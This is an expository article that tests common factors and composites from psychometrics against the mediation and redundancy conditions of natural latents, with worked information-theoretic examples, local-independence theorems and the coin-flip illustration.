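# Common factors and composites tested against the mediation and redundancy conditions of natural latents

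## Factor models, composites and natural latents

Researchers often want to replace many related measurements with one number. With a factor model, they assume that an unobserved variable makes all the measurements correlate. A composite is a weighted sum of the measurements. Natural latents are a newer idea, from work on when two people or machines with different models of the world can still share a concept. A natural latent is a summary variable that meets two conditions, and both can be tested on factors and composites.

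### Ten items, two readings

The Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale is a questionnaire of ten items whose answers correlate. Five items are about positive feelings and five about negative ones, each with a four-point answer. One way to summarise the answers is to treat them as effects of a single trait, self-esteem, which each person has in some amount. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, an article on testing the fit of factor models, reports that psychologists first read the scale this way, but that later studies found evidence for two or more factors. The other way is to treat the ten answers as components of an index, like the prices in a price index.

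Researchers usually treat another ten-item questionnaire, the Adverse Childhood Experiences Scale, as an index. It asks whether a person experienced various forms of abuse, neglect and household dysfunction, and the score is the number of yes answers, from 0 to 10. The items on an index can also correlate. In a sample of pregnant women, *Association of Adverse Childhood Experiences with Fear of Childbirth and Prenatal Attachment* found a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items of a scale go together, of 0.641. The researchers were wary of reading much into the figure because the scale counts a mixed set of experiences and was not designed to measure one psychological trait.

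Psychologists call the trait reading "reflective", since the answers reflect the trait. Its simplest form is the one-factor model:

X_i = a_i F + e_i, for i = 1, ..., n

Here X_i is the answer to item i, which psychologists call an indicator. F is the common factor, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The loading a_i is how strongly the factor moves item i, and the error term e_i, with variance v_i, covers whatever affects that item alone. The errors are independent of F and of one another. The ratio s_i = a_i²/v_i is the item's signal-to-noise ratio. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) sets out the general version with several factors and normal distributions, and traces the approach to Charles Spearman, who looked for a general intelligence factor in correlated measurements of scholastic ability.

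The equation can be tested against the covariances between items. Because the errors are uncorrelated, the covariance of items i and j comes entirely from F and equals a_i a_j. If the items are standardised to variance 1 and every loading is 0.7, then every pair of items must correlate at 0.49, each error variance is 0.51, and each signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.96. With ten items, the model has to reproduce 45 correlations from ten loadings.

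The index reading goes by the name "formative", because the items form the variable. Its equation runs the other way:

C = w_1 X_1 + ... + w_n X_n

The weights w_i may come from a convention (all equal to 1 in the childhood scale) or from a statistical procedure such as principal component analysis, which finds the weights that capture the most variance. Researchers sometimes interpret the resulting components as traits, but Borsboom (2006) objects that a component depends on its items just as a sum score does. Some formative models add a disturbance term for causes that the items leave out. A composite in the strict sense has no such term, so the answers and the weights determine C exactly.

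This equation does not restrict the correlations among its indicators. For example, the sum of a person's shoe size and rent is a composite. A composite does not explain why its indicators covary, and changing its items or weights changes its meaning as well as its value (Kruasom, 2026, *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*).

Dependence therefore runs from F to the items in a reflective model and from the items to C in a composite, so intervening on one item can change C but not F. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* gives the example of mediocre thermometers, whose readings all follow the temperature. Warming one thermometer with a hand changes its reading but not the temperature of the room. By contrast, Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, note that a person who finishes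 four years of college gains socioeconomic status even if their income, occupation and neighbourhood stay the same, while a promotion raises status without adding any schooling. Removing a thermometer makes the estimate of the temperature slightly worse, whereas removing education from socioeconomic status produces a different variable.

The two readings are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is often identical. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, has nine items scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025) draws it both ways. In the reflective diagram, depression exists whether or not anyone measures it and causes symptoms such as tiredness and poor concentration, so the total is an estimate of F. In the formative diagram, the symptoms have separate causes (ageing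 may cause tiredness, for example), and "depression" is a label for the pattern they make. The total is then C itself, and there is no underlying variable for it to estimate.

Franklin and colleagues treat the two diagrams as competing hypotheses, and prefer to choose between them by theory rather than by fit to a particular dataset. That seems right, because correlations are a poor guide to the direction of dependence. Stenner and colleagues point out that Rasch analysis, a standard method for placing people and questionnaire items on one scale, uses only associations, so a good fit is compatible with either direction. Similarly, *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant*, an audit of an index built from word counts, could not determine from the data whether the index's six indicators were manifestations of one attribute or ingredients of an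 index.

### The translation question

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) approach unobserved variables differently in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who hold probabilities about their surroundings and update them on evidence. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of everything they might observe in some set of data, but their models may contain quite different latent variables, meaning variables that are not in the data.

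An informal companion piece, *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, gives a toy example in which Alice models a long run of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet about the numbers, but Bob's network need not contain anything that resembles the die's bias.

Alice wants to know when her latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers. The guarantee must hold for any latent Bob might use, provided his latent accounts for all the dependence between the separate parts of the data.

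Wentworth and Lorell connect this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's worry that models with the same testable predictions can have completely different internal structures. The applications they have in mind include translation between humans and AI systems and the survival of scientific concepts when a new theory replaces an old one. They also ask how a scientist can rigorously justify the choice of concepts in a model, giving factor models in psychology as an example. They do not work out that example, but analyse coin flips, a gas, a die and a Markov chain instead.

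But the question does apply to questionnaires. Suppose two research teams predict the answers to the ten self-esteem items equally well, one with a single factor F and the other with a detailed model of people's upbringing and circumstances. If F is a function of the other team's variables, then "self-esteem" refers to something in both models, even if the teams name it differently. Otherwise, F may be only a convenience in the first team's equations.

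Alice gets her guarantee exactly when her latent meets two conditions. *Mediation* requires that the observed variables be independent given the latent. *Redundancy* requires that separate parts of the data each be enough to recover the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both a natural latent, and their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the state of a distant chunk.

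Both conditions concern only the joint distribution of the latent and the data, so one can test either a composite or a factor against them without first settling the direction of causation. The joint distribution of the composite C with its items follows directly from the observed answers and the weights, but the factor F is unobserved, so its joint distribution with the items comes from the fitted model, which may be wrong.

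### Measuring the conditions in bits

Real data almost never satisfy either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow each condition an error, which they measure with quantities from information theory. Witten (2018) derives all the basic quantities in a few pages of *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*.

Suppose a trait F is either high or low, with equal probability, and a questionnaire has two yes-or-no items, X_1 and X_2. Each answer matches the trait (yes for high, no for low) with probability 0.9, and errors on the two items are independent.

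*Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does F before any answers are known. After one answer, the uncertainty about F falls to 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split, because a single yes makes the trait 90% likely to be high. This remaining uncertainty is called *conditional entropy*, written H(F | X_1). Given both answers, the average uncertainty is 0.26 bits. The two answers agree 82% of the time, which leaves less than a tenth of a bit, but in the other 18% of cases they cancel out and the uncertainty is 1 bit again.

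*Mutual information*, written I, is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One answer gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the trait. Someone who has seen X_1 can predict X_2 with 82% accuracy. An 82–18 split has an entropy of 0.68 bits, so I(X_1; X_2) is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits.

*Conditional mutual information* is the mutual information between two variables when a third is already known. Here I(X_1; X_2 | F) is zero, because once the trait is known, a slip on one item gives no information about a slip on the other. If the two items instead shared a confusing phrase, so that anyone who slipped on one slipped on both, the answers would always agree, and even a person who knew the trait would learn 0.47 bits about X_2 from X_1.

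*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. If P is the true distribution and Q a hypothesis about it, the divergence is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over the outcomes. Witten explains it as the rate at which repeated observations would show Q to be false. In the original example, the true distribution of the two answers is 0.41 for yes-yes, 0.41 for no-no and 0.09 for each of the mixed pairs. The hypothesis that the answers are unrelated assigns 0.25 to each pair. The divergence is 0.32 bits, which equals the mutual information because mutual information is defined as the divergence of the true joint distribution from independence.

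Wentworth and Lorell's mediation error is a KL divergence of this kind. It compares the true joint distribution of latent and data with the one that would hold if the observed variables were independent given the latent. For two indicators and a latent L, it equals I(X_1; X_2 | L). Their redundancy error is the conditional entropy of the latent given one part of the data, H(L | X_i). Both errors are in bits and equal zero in the ideal case.

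A variable can do well on one condition and badly on the other. For the trait in the example, the mediation error is zero, but the redundancy error is 0.47 bits, nearly half of the total uncertainty about the trait. The error is this large even though the items track the trait closely. An answer that matches the trait nine times in ten correlates with it at 0.8, above the loading of 0.7 used earlier. For a constant, a "latent" with the same value for everybody, the redundancy error is zero because there is nothing to recover, but the mediation error is 0.32 bits, all of the dependence between the answers.

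Psychologists use the word "redundancy" in a somewhat different sense. In *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, Edwards (2011) borrows the phrase "useful redundancy" for reflective items that express the same meaning in different words. He also reports that guidelines for formative measures advise the reverse, with each item covering a distinct aspect and overlaps removed. Both pieces of advice concern what the items mean. They don't show how accurately a person could infer F from the answers, or how much of C a person could work out from a few of its ingredients.

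## Local independence is the mediation condition, and it is not enough

Psychologists used the mediation condition long before natural latents were named. They call it local independence, and every reflective model assumes it. But for any set of questionnaire answers, some latent satisfies the condition perfectly, and many such latents are useless.

### The same factorisation

Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Modeling of Local Dependence*, define local independence for test items that a person gets right or wrong. In the notation used here, their definition is:

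P(X_1, ..., X_n | L) = P(X_1 | L) × ... × P(X_n | L)

Among people with the same value of L, the probability of any pattern of answers is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. Wentworth and Lorell write mediation as a factorisation of the joint distribution of the latent and the data:

P(L, X_1, ..., X_n) = P(L) × P(X_1 | L) × ... × P(X_n | L)

Dividing both sides by P(L) gives the psychometric equation, so a latent meets one definition exactly when it meets the other. Neither definition restricts L, which can be a number, a list of numbers or an unordered category.

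Noventa and colleagues stress that local independence is separate from the number of traits a test measures. Two of their arithmetic items are "2 + 3 = ?" and "3 + 2 = ?", and anyone who masters one also masters the other. Even someone who knew a child's arithmetic ability exactly would learn something about the second answer from the first. The items measure only one trait, but they depend on each other directly. If a researcher fits a one-factor model anyway, the estimated loadings of such items are too high.

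### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

The errors in the one-factor model above are independent, but researchers who use linear factor analysis often assume only that the errors are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. Johnson (2014) defines the model this way in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*. He notes that without normal distributions, the factor may remove the correlations between indicators but leave them dependent. When the factor and the errors are jointly normal, the two assumptions are equivalent because zero correlation implies independence.

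Errors can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose that nine respondents in ten answer two items attentively, with an error of exactly 0 on both. The tenth is careless and has an error of +1 or −1 on each item, decided by separate coin flips. The errors have a correlation of zero, because +1 on one item goes with +1 and −1 on the other equally often. But anyone who knows a respondent's F and sees an error on the first item can tell that the respondent is careless, so the second answer must be off too. The mediation error is 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split. A factor analysis of the correlations would not detect this dependence.

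With yes-or-no items, two uncorrelated answers are always independent, so the problem can arise only with three or more items. Suppose that among people with the same trait value, the answers to X_1 and X_2 are independent coin flips, and that people say yes to X_3 exactly when their first two answers agree. Every pair of items is independent, but any two answers determine the third, and the mediation error is one bit. This pattern satisfies the pairwise version of local independence, which requires only that each pair of items have zero covariance given the latent. According to Noventa and colleagues, researchers often use the pairwise version because the full condition is restrictive.

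The three-item pattern is mostly a logical possibility. Careless answering is a more serious worry, since it could plausibly happen on any long questionnaire.

### From residual correlations to bits

Psychometricians usually measure violations of local independence by residual correlations, meaning the correlations that remain between items after they have subtracted what the latent accounts for. Wentworth and Lorell use KL divergence. For a pair of normally distributed indicators with residual correlation r, the conversion is:

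I(X_1; X_2 | L) = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

With r = 0.2, the term in brackets is 0.96 and the mediation error is about 0.03 bits. The error is 0.007 bits with r = 0.1 and 0.21 bits with r = 0.5. For small r, the error grows roughly with the square of r, so doubling r roughly quadruples the error. For comparison, two items with loadings of 0.7 have a correlation of 0.49, which amounts to 0.20 bits of mutual information before conditioning on the factor.

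Small violations add up over a long questionnaire. Suppose that, given self-esteem, the five positive items of the Rosenberg scale still correlate with one another at 0.2 because of their wording, as do the five negative items, with no residual correlation between the two groups. For more than two normal indicators, the determinant of the residual correlation matrix replaces 1 − r² in the formula. The total is 0.44 bits, although no single pair contributes more than 0.03 bits.

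The two measures can also disagree, even for a pair of yes-or-no items. Noventa and colleagues show that the gap between the observed proportions of answer pairs and the proportions a model predicts equals the conditional covariance averaged over the latent, so positive and negative covariances can cancel. For example, suppose that people high on a trait say yes to each of two items 70% of the time, and people low on it say yes 30% of the time. If the groups are equally large and the covariance is +0.05 in the high group and −0.05 in the low group, the average covariance is zero. The mediation error is still 0.04 bits, because the divergence is positive in both groups.

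Bits are therefore the more complete measure, but they are harder to estimate. Ten yes-or-no items have 1,024 possible answer patterns, and a researcher would need the probability of each one at every value of an unobserved latent. A residual correlation can be computed from just two items at a time, and its sign shows whether they correlate more or less than the model predicts.

Both fields need some tolerance for error. Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Nonparametric Item Response Theory in Action*, state that local independence never holds exactly in practice. They describe a good deal of research on how large the conditional covariances can be before a simple one-trait model becomes invalid. Psychometricians use the model to rank people on the trait, so they can tolerate violations that leave the ranking intact. Wentworth and Lorell want to bound how much uncertainty about Alice's latent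 could remain for someone who knows Bob's, and any mediation error loosens that bound.

### Populations and credences

Junker (1990), in *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations*, takes the probabilities in a test model to describe a randomly chosen examinee, so P(L) is the distribution of the trait in some population of examinees. In Wentworth and Lorell's work, the probabilities are an agent's credences. Alice can be unsure of the temperature of a single container of gas, even if the container doesn't come from a population of containers.

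The algebra is the same on either reading, so a theorem proved for one applies to the other. But the readings differ in which latents make sense. Junker counts a latent trait as useful only if it varies among examinees, since a test cannot sort people by something they all have to the same degree. An agent, however, can be uncertain about a physical constant even though it never varies.

If a researcher knows the population frequencies and nothing else about the next respondent, she can sensibly use those frequencies as her credences, and the two readings give the same numbers. The readings can diverge when she knows the respondent personally or when the population changes. For example, among people an employer has selected for high ability, ability varies less and test items correlate less, although each item may be related to ability as before.

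### The causal reading of the common factor

Neither equation requires the latent to cause the indicators. X_1 and X_2 are independent given L if L causes both, but also if X_1 causes L and L causes X_2. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, point out that any observed correlations among three such variables support the two structures equally, though an experiment that changed the middle variable could distinguish them. Wentworth and Lorell draw mediation as a diagram with arrows from the latent to the data, but the arrows express only the factorisation, so a distribution in which the latent and the data are mutually independent also satisfies the diagram.

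Psychologists disagree about whether a common factor should be anything more than this. Some treat the factor descriptively, as a compact summary of what the indicators share. Van Bork and colleagues give three arguments for interpreting it causally when researchers use the model to measure a psychological construct.

One study of ten common mental disorders found a general factor, called the p factor, behind their tendency to occur together. If the p factor is a common cause, it explains this overlap and researchers can look for it, but if it is only a summary, the finding just restates that the disorders overlap.

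They also argue that a factor model can leave out relevant information. Questions about vegetables, sugar and junk food are all indicators of healthy eating, and the answers would probably fit a one-factor model. But one person may eat vegetables because they have a large garden, and another may avoid sugar because their parents were strict. Both facts are relevant to how healthily these people eat, yet the model assigns them to the error terms. Ignoring what is unique to each item makes sense if the construct is a common cause of the items, but healthy eating is not a common cause of them.

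Someone who believes in a common cause has a reason to expect local independence, meaning that the indicators are independent given that cause. Van Bork and colleagues think someone who only wants a summary has no such reason and could just as well use principal components, which do not make the indicators conditionally independent.

This last argument seems too strong, because there are other reasons to want I(X_1; X_2 | L) = 0. A latent that mediates carries everything that one part of the data can reveal about another, which is useful to anyone who wants to predict some answers from others. Wentworth and Lorell ask for mediation on roughly these grounds and make no causal claim. The argument from healthy eating is more convincing, because it depends on what the construct means.

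Van Bork and colleagues also accept that a one-factor model's good fit is weak evidence for a common cause, since four indicators that influence one another directly can fit the model well too. Correlations cannot test the causal reading, but experiments could, because changing one indicator would change the others if they influenced one another directly.

### A mediator always exists

There is a more basic reason not to infer a common cause from local independence. In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, Suppes and Zanotti (1981) proved that a set of two-valued variables has a latent that makes them conditionally independent if and only if the variables have a joint probability distribution.

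If there is such a latent, averaging over its values gives the joint distribution, which proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, Suppes and Zanotti construct a latent L. With n yes-or-no items there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers. They give each pattern a different number and define L as the number of the pattern that the person produced. Given L, every answer is certain, so the answers are trivially independent.

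In the earlier two-item example, let L be 1 for yes-yes, 2 for yes-no, 3 for no-yes and 4 for no-no. Given L = 2, a yes on X_1 and a no on X_2 each have probability 1, and the product of these probabilities equals the probability of the yes-no pattern. The same is true for the other three values, so L satisfies local independence exactly.

Suppes, de Barros and Oas (1996), in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, extend the result from yes-or-no answers to variables that are continuous or have any finite number of values. They credit this general theorem to Suppes and Zanotti together with Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*.

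The requirement of a joint distribution can fail in quantum mechanics, where Suppes and Zanotti found their main application. Physicists can measure some quantities only in certain combinations, and there may be no joint distribution that matches the results for all of them. For example, no joint distribution over three yes-or-no quantities can make every pair always disagree, because if the first differs from the second and the second from the third, the first and third must agree.

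For a questionnaire, the requirement is nearly trivial, because a joint distribution exists whenever each respondent answers every item. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, concluded that researchers in psychology and sociology can always find a latent trait if they place no restrictions on it. He thought the literature on latent traits had largely missed this. As an exception, he mentions that researchers cannot directly collect the joint distribution of a person's score on a test and the score the same person would get after taking a practice test.

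Suppes and Zanotti wrote that the "artificial character" of the latent they had constructed severely limits its scientific interest. It just restates the data. Letting L be the full list of answers, (X_1, ..., X_n), does the same thing more directly.

A list of all the answers but one is also a mediator. Given X_1 to X_(n−1), only X_n is still uncertain, so no dependence between the variables can remain. With two variables, either X_1 or X_2 alone is a mediator between them. Wentworth and Lorell call these mediators trivial and use them to prove that redundancy is necessary for Alice's guarantee.

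A trivial mediator and a proper factor can lie on a continuum. For two normal variables with a positive correlation ρ, Suppes constructs a common cause that has a correlation of √ρ with each. If ρ is 0.49, this is the one-factor model with two loadings of 0.7. But local independence requires only that the loadings multiply to 0.49, so loadings of 0.98 and 0.5 also satisfy it, as do loadings of 1 and 0.49. In the last case X_1 has no error variance, so the latent is X_1 itself.

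Johnson's version of the factor model excludes this endpoint because he assumes that every error has positive variance. He proves that under this assumption no weighted sum of the indicators can be the common factor, because the factor and the n errors span n + 1 independent dimensions and the n indicators span only n. His proof does not cover the trivial mediators, because local independence alone does not require any error.

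A milder form of the problem also comes up in ordinary test analysis. Noventa and colleagues report that a model with several traits can be empirically indistinguishable from a model with one trait and direct dependence between items. A researcher who finds residual correlations can therefore often remove them by adding a trait, even if people have no such trait.

### What psychometrics adds

Since local independence excludes nothing, psychometricians combine it with two other assumptions. *Monotonicity* means that the probability of a positive answer to any item never falls as the latent rises. *Unidimensionality* means that the latent is a single number. (Junker also considers a looser version, with far fewer dimensions than items.) Junker shows that if a researcher drops any one of the three assumptions, the rest fit every possible distribution of yes-or-no answers. The latents already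 introduced are enough to see why:

- Without a limit on dimensions, the full list of answers qualifies. The probability of a yes on item i is 0 or 1, depending on the i-th entry in the list, so it never falls as the entries rise.
- Without monotonicity, Suppes and Zanotti's pattern number qualifies. It is a single number, but as it goes from 1 to 4 in the two-item example, the probability of a yes on X_2 goes 1, 0, 1, 0.
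- Without local independence, a constant qualifies.

Data can refute the three assumptions taken together, because Holland and Rosenbaum proved that they imply a property called *conditional association*. Suppose the items are divided into two sets, Y and Z, and a group of people is selected by any rule that uses only their answers to Z. Within that group, any two scores computed from Y must have a covariance of zero or more, provided that neither score ever falls when an answer changes from negative to positive.

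Suppose we select the people who gave exactly two positive answers to items 7 to 10 of a ten-item test. We give each person two scores, the number of positive answers to items 1 to 3 and the number to items 4 to 6. By local independence, the selection affects these items only by changing the group's trait distribution, and the two scores are independent among people with the same trait value. By monotonicity, both expected scores rise with the trait, and they rise together because the trait is a single number. The covariance between the scores in the group therefore cannot be negative.

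Rosenbaum showed in *Testing the Conditional Independence and Monotonicity Assumptions of Item Response Theory* that local independence and monotonicity also rule out a negative covariance between any two scores that share items.

With two traits, the argument can fail. Ellis and Sijtsma (2023), in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*, consider items that measure two independent traits. Among people with about the same total on the remaining items, those who are high on one trait tend to be low on the other. Within such a group, an item for the first trait therefore tends to correlate negatively with an item for the second, which shows that the items measure more than one trait.

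Conditional association involves too many inequalities for researchers to check, even for a fairly short test. Most use simpler checks, such as whether all items correlate positively, or whether people with higher totals on the other items do better on each item. Ellis and Sijtsma prove that these checks can't reveal a second dimension, because models with several independent traits pass them too. Satisfying every inequality would still not prove that a short test measures one trait, although Ellis and Junker found conditions that are sufficient for infinite sequences of items.

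Linear factor analysis assumes straight-line relations, which leads to sharper restrictions. Johnson's example has four items with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation between items 1 and 2 is 0.48 and that between items 3 and 4 is 0.20, so their product is 0.096. Pairing item 1 with item 3 and item 2 with item 4 gives 0.40 × 0.24, which is also 0.096. The third pairing gives the same product, which would rarely happen with four arbitrary variables.

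Other restrictions on the latent also have testable consequences. Suppes and colleagues discuss a symmetry condition from physics, for two variables with values +1 and −1 that are interchangeable in the data. If the two must also have the same expected value at every value of the latent, a suitable latent exists only when their correlation is not negative. This is because the variables are independent given the latent, so their overall covariance equals the variance of their shared conditional expected value, which cannot be negative.

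### What redundancy adds instead

Wentworth and Lorell do not require the latent to be one-dimensional or monotone. One of their examples is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. The colour has no natural order, but a small patch of the picture can be enough to identify it. Redundancy concerns how much each part of the data reveals about the latent, regardless of the form of the relation.

Conversely, the psychometric assumptions constrain the form of the relation but not its strength. Ten items with loadings of 0.1 satisfy all of them, although the factor accounts for only 1% of each item's variance.

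In the two-item example, each answer matches the trait with probability 0.9. The redundancy error here is the larger of H(L | X_1) and H(L | X_2). The two approaches sort the candidate latents as follows.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | One-dimensional and monotone? | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait F | 0 | Yes | 0.47 |
| X_1 alone | 0 | Yes | 0.68 |
| Both answers as a list | 0 | No, two dimensions | 0.68 |
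| Pattern number | 0 | No, not monotone | 0.68 |
| A constant | 0.32 | Yes | 0 |

The psychometric assumptions exclude the list, the pattern number and the constant, but not X_1. With only two items that correlate positively, X_1 satisfies those assumptions as well as the trait does. A third item of the same quality would exclude X_1, because X_2 and X_3 still share 0.09 bits once X_1 is known. The redundancy condition counts against all the trivial mediators, because knowing the other answer leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about each of them.

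But the trait also fails exact redundancy, and in this example no latent satisfies both conditions exactly. Suppose a latent could be recovered without error from either answer alone. It would have the same value for yes-yes and yes-no, since X_1 is the same in both, and the same value for yes-no and no-no, since X_2 is the same in both. By the same reasoning, it would have that value for no-yes too, so it would be a constant, and a constant does not mediate.

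## Redundancy and what it adds to mediation

In the two-item example, the trait fails redundancy because a single answer is weak evidence about it. With ten items of the same quality, someone who sees half the answers can usually tell whether the trait is high or low. Whether the trait counts as redundant therefore depends on how much of the questionnaire must be enough to infer it, and the several versions of the condition differ on this.

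### Which parts have to be enough

Let A be a set of items and X_A the answers to them. The error in recovering a latent L from these answers is H(L | X_A). The versions differ in the sets for which this error has to be small:

- *Strong redundancy*: every single item.
- *Weak redundancy*: every set that leaves out just one item.
- *Redundancy over two halves*: both halves of one particular split.
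- *Redundancy over large subsets*: every set of at least k items, where the researcher fixes k in advance.

Adding answers never increases H(L | X_A), so a latent that passes the strong version passes all the others. The large-subset version is the same as the strong one when k is 1 and the weak one when k is n − 1. A latent that passes on two halves passes the weak version, because one half is still complete whichever item a person leaves out.

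A latent can pass the redundancy test on two halves of the items without being recoverable from every subset of that size. Suppose items 1 and 6 of a ten-item questionnaire ask for a person's age and the other eight concern diet. Items 1 to 5 reveal the age, and so do items 6 to 10, but items 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 do not.

The choice of version can matter a great deal, as it does when the trait F from the two-item example has ten answers of the same quality instead of two.

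| Answers seen | Uncertainty left about F (bits) | Reduction from seeing the rest (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.469 | 0.466 |
| Any five | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Any nine | 0.0046 | 0.0019 |
| All ten | 0.0027 | 0 |

The strong redundancy error is about a hundred times the weak one for the same trait and items. A researcher who tolerates an error of 0.05 bits would reject the trait on single items and accept it on halves.

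### Stochastic and deterministic redundancy

The two columns of numbers in the table correspond to two ways of measuring the error. If B is the set of items outside A, the conditions are:

Deterministic: H(L | X_A) ≤ ε

Stochastic: I(L; X_B | X_A) ≤ ε

Deterministic redundancy requires that the answers in A nearly fix the value of L. Stochastic redundancy requires only that the remaining answers add little information about L once those in A are known. The deterministic error is H(L | X_A). The stochastic error is H(L | X_A) minus H(L | X_A, X_B), the uncertainty about L that remains given all the answers, so it is never larger than the deterministic error.

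For the ten-item trait that difference is tiny, but it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose L is the temperature of a gas together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. No measurement of the gas reveals the toss, so L fails deterministic redundancy by at least one bit, but it satisfies stochastic redundancy as well as the temperature alone does.

A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives a more everyday case. A cold bathroom fogs the mirror and gives a person goose pimples, both at about the same threshold temperature. Someone who sees the fog learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples, so the temperature is stochastically redundant. Nobody could read the temperature off the mirror, but they could tell whether the room is above or below the threshold, and that is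 a deterministically redundant latent.

The two kinds of redundancy give Alice different guarantees. In an earlier version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents and could guarantee only that Alice's latent is independent of the data given Bob's latent. Bob would then know everything Alice's latent reveals about the data, but not necessarily the latent's value. Wentworth and Lorell say they switched to deterministic latents because the stochastic version required a confusing caveat on every result.

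### A mediator determines every redundant latent

Suppose that L mediates between X_1 and X_2, which can be single answers or whole blocks of answers. Suppose also that a person could recover another latent, L', from either X_1 or X_2 alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that anyone who knows L can then recover L'. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a 2024 post with a short version of the theorem, compares L to a pipe between X_1 and X_2. If the same information is present at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe.

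Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, but it also follows from a few lines of information theory. Start by splitting the uncertainty about L' for someone who knows L into what would remain after seeing X_1 and what X_1 would remove:

H(L' | L) = H(L' | L, X_1) + I(L'; X_1 | L)

The first term is at most H(L' | X_1), because knowing L as well cannot increase the uncertainty. For the other term, note that L' and X_2 together are at least as informative about X_1 as L' alone. The information from the pair is the information from X_2 plus whatever L' adds to it, so:

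I(L'; X_1 | L) ≤ I(X_1; X_2 | L) + I(L'; X_1 | L, X_2)

What L' adds is at most H(L' | X_2), because no variable can share more information about L' than there is uncertainty about it. Putting the pieces together gives:

H(L' | L) ≤ I(X_1; X_2 | L) + H(L' | X_1) + H(L' | X_2)

The right-hand side is the mediation error of L plus the two redundancy errors of L'. If all three are zero, L' is a function of L.

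The proof assumes nothing about how L and L' are related, except that each is related to the data. This matters for the translation problem because Alice's and Bob's latents belong to different models, and neither model gives a joint distribution for the two.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it from either side. It has three consequences:

- *Minimality*. Any other mediator determines the natural latent. A mediator may contain more than the natural latent does, but not less.
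- *Maximality*. The natural latent determines every other redundant latent, so nothing else that is recoverable from each part goes beyond it.
- *Uniqueness*. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. They may have different labels or units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but they carry the same information.

With approximate latents, each of these holds to within the sum of the relevant errors, a bound that can be too loose to be useful. For the two-item trait, the redundancy errors are 0.47 bits each, so another exact mediator might leave up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty about a trait that carries only one bit. For the ten-item trait split into halves, the corresponding figure is 0.09 bits.

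### Why translation requires redundancy

Alice's guarantee follows from minimality. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's determines it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice the guarantee. X_1 and X_2 each trivially mediate between X_1 and X_2, so Bob may use either one as his latent. The guarantee must hold for every latent Bob may choose, so Alice's latent must be a function of X_1 alone and also a function of X_2 alone, which is exactly the redundancy condition.

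The argument also works when redundancy holds only approximately. For Alice to be sure that no exact mediator leaves more than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about her latent, X_1 and X_2 must each leave at most 0.01 bits. Conversely, if X_1 and X_2 each leave at most 0.01 bits, then no exact mediator leaves more than 0.02 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that redundancy is necessary "absent further constraints" on Bob, which leaves him free to use X_1 as his latent. That choice may seem unreasonable, since a psychologist who believes in a trait does not model self-esteem as a person's answer to the first question. If Alice knew that Bob's latents always had some further property, a weaker condition might be enough for her. But she would need to know this about every model she might want to translate into, including scientific theories that nobody has written yet.

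The proof of the guarantee requires Bob's latent to mediate and Alice's to be redundant, but it doesn't require Alice's to mediate as well. Any redundant latent, even a constant, translates perfectly into any model, however little of the data it accounts for. Redundancy makes Alice's latent translatable, and mediation ensures that her latent captures everything the parts of the data share.

### A coin flipped two thousand times

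Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of the theorem. Carol has a coin whose bias (its probability of heads) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records only whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is an exact mediator because the two batches are independent once it is known. The median of the first batch is close to redundant because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

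Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the other batch's median is in real doubt only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

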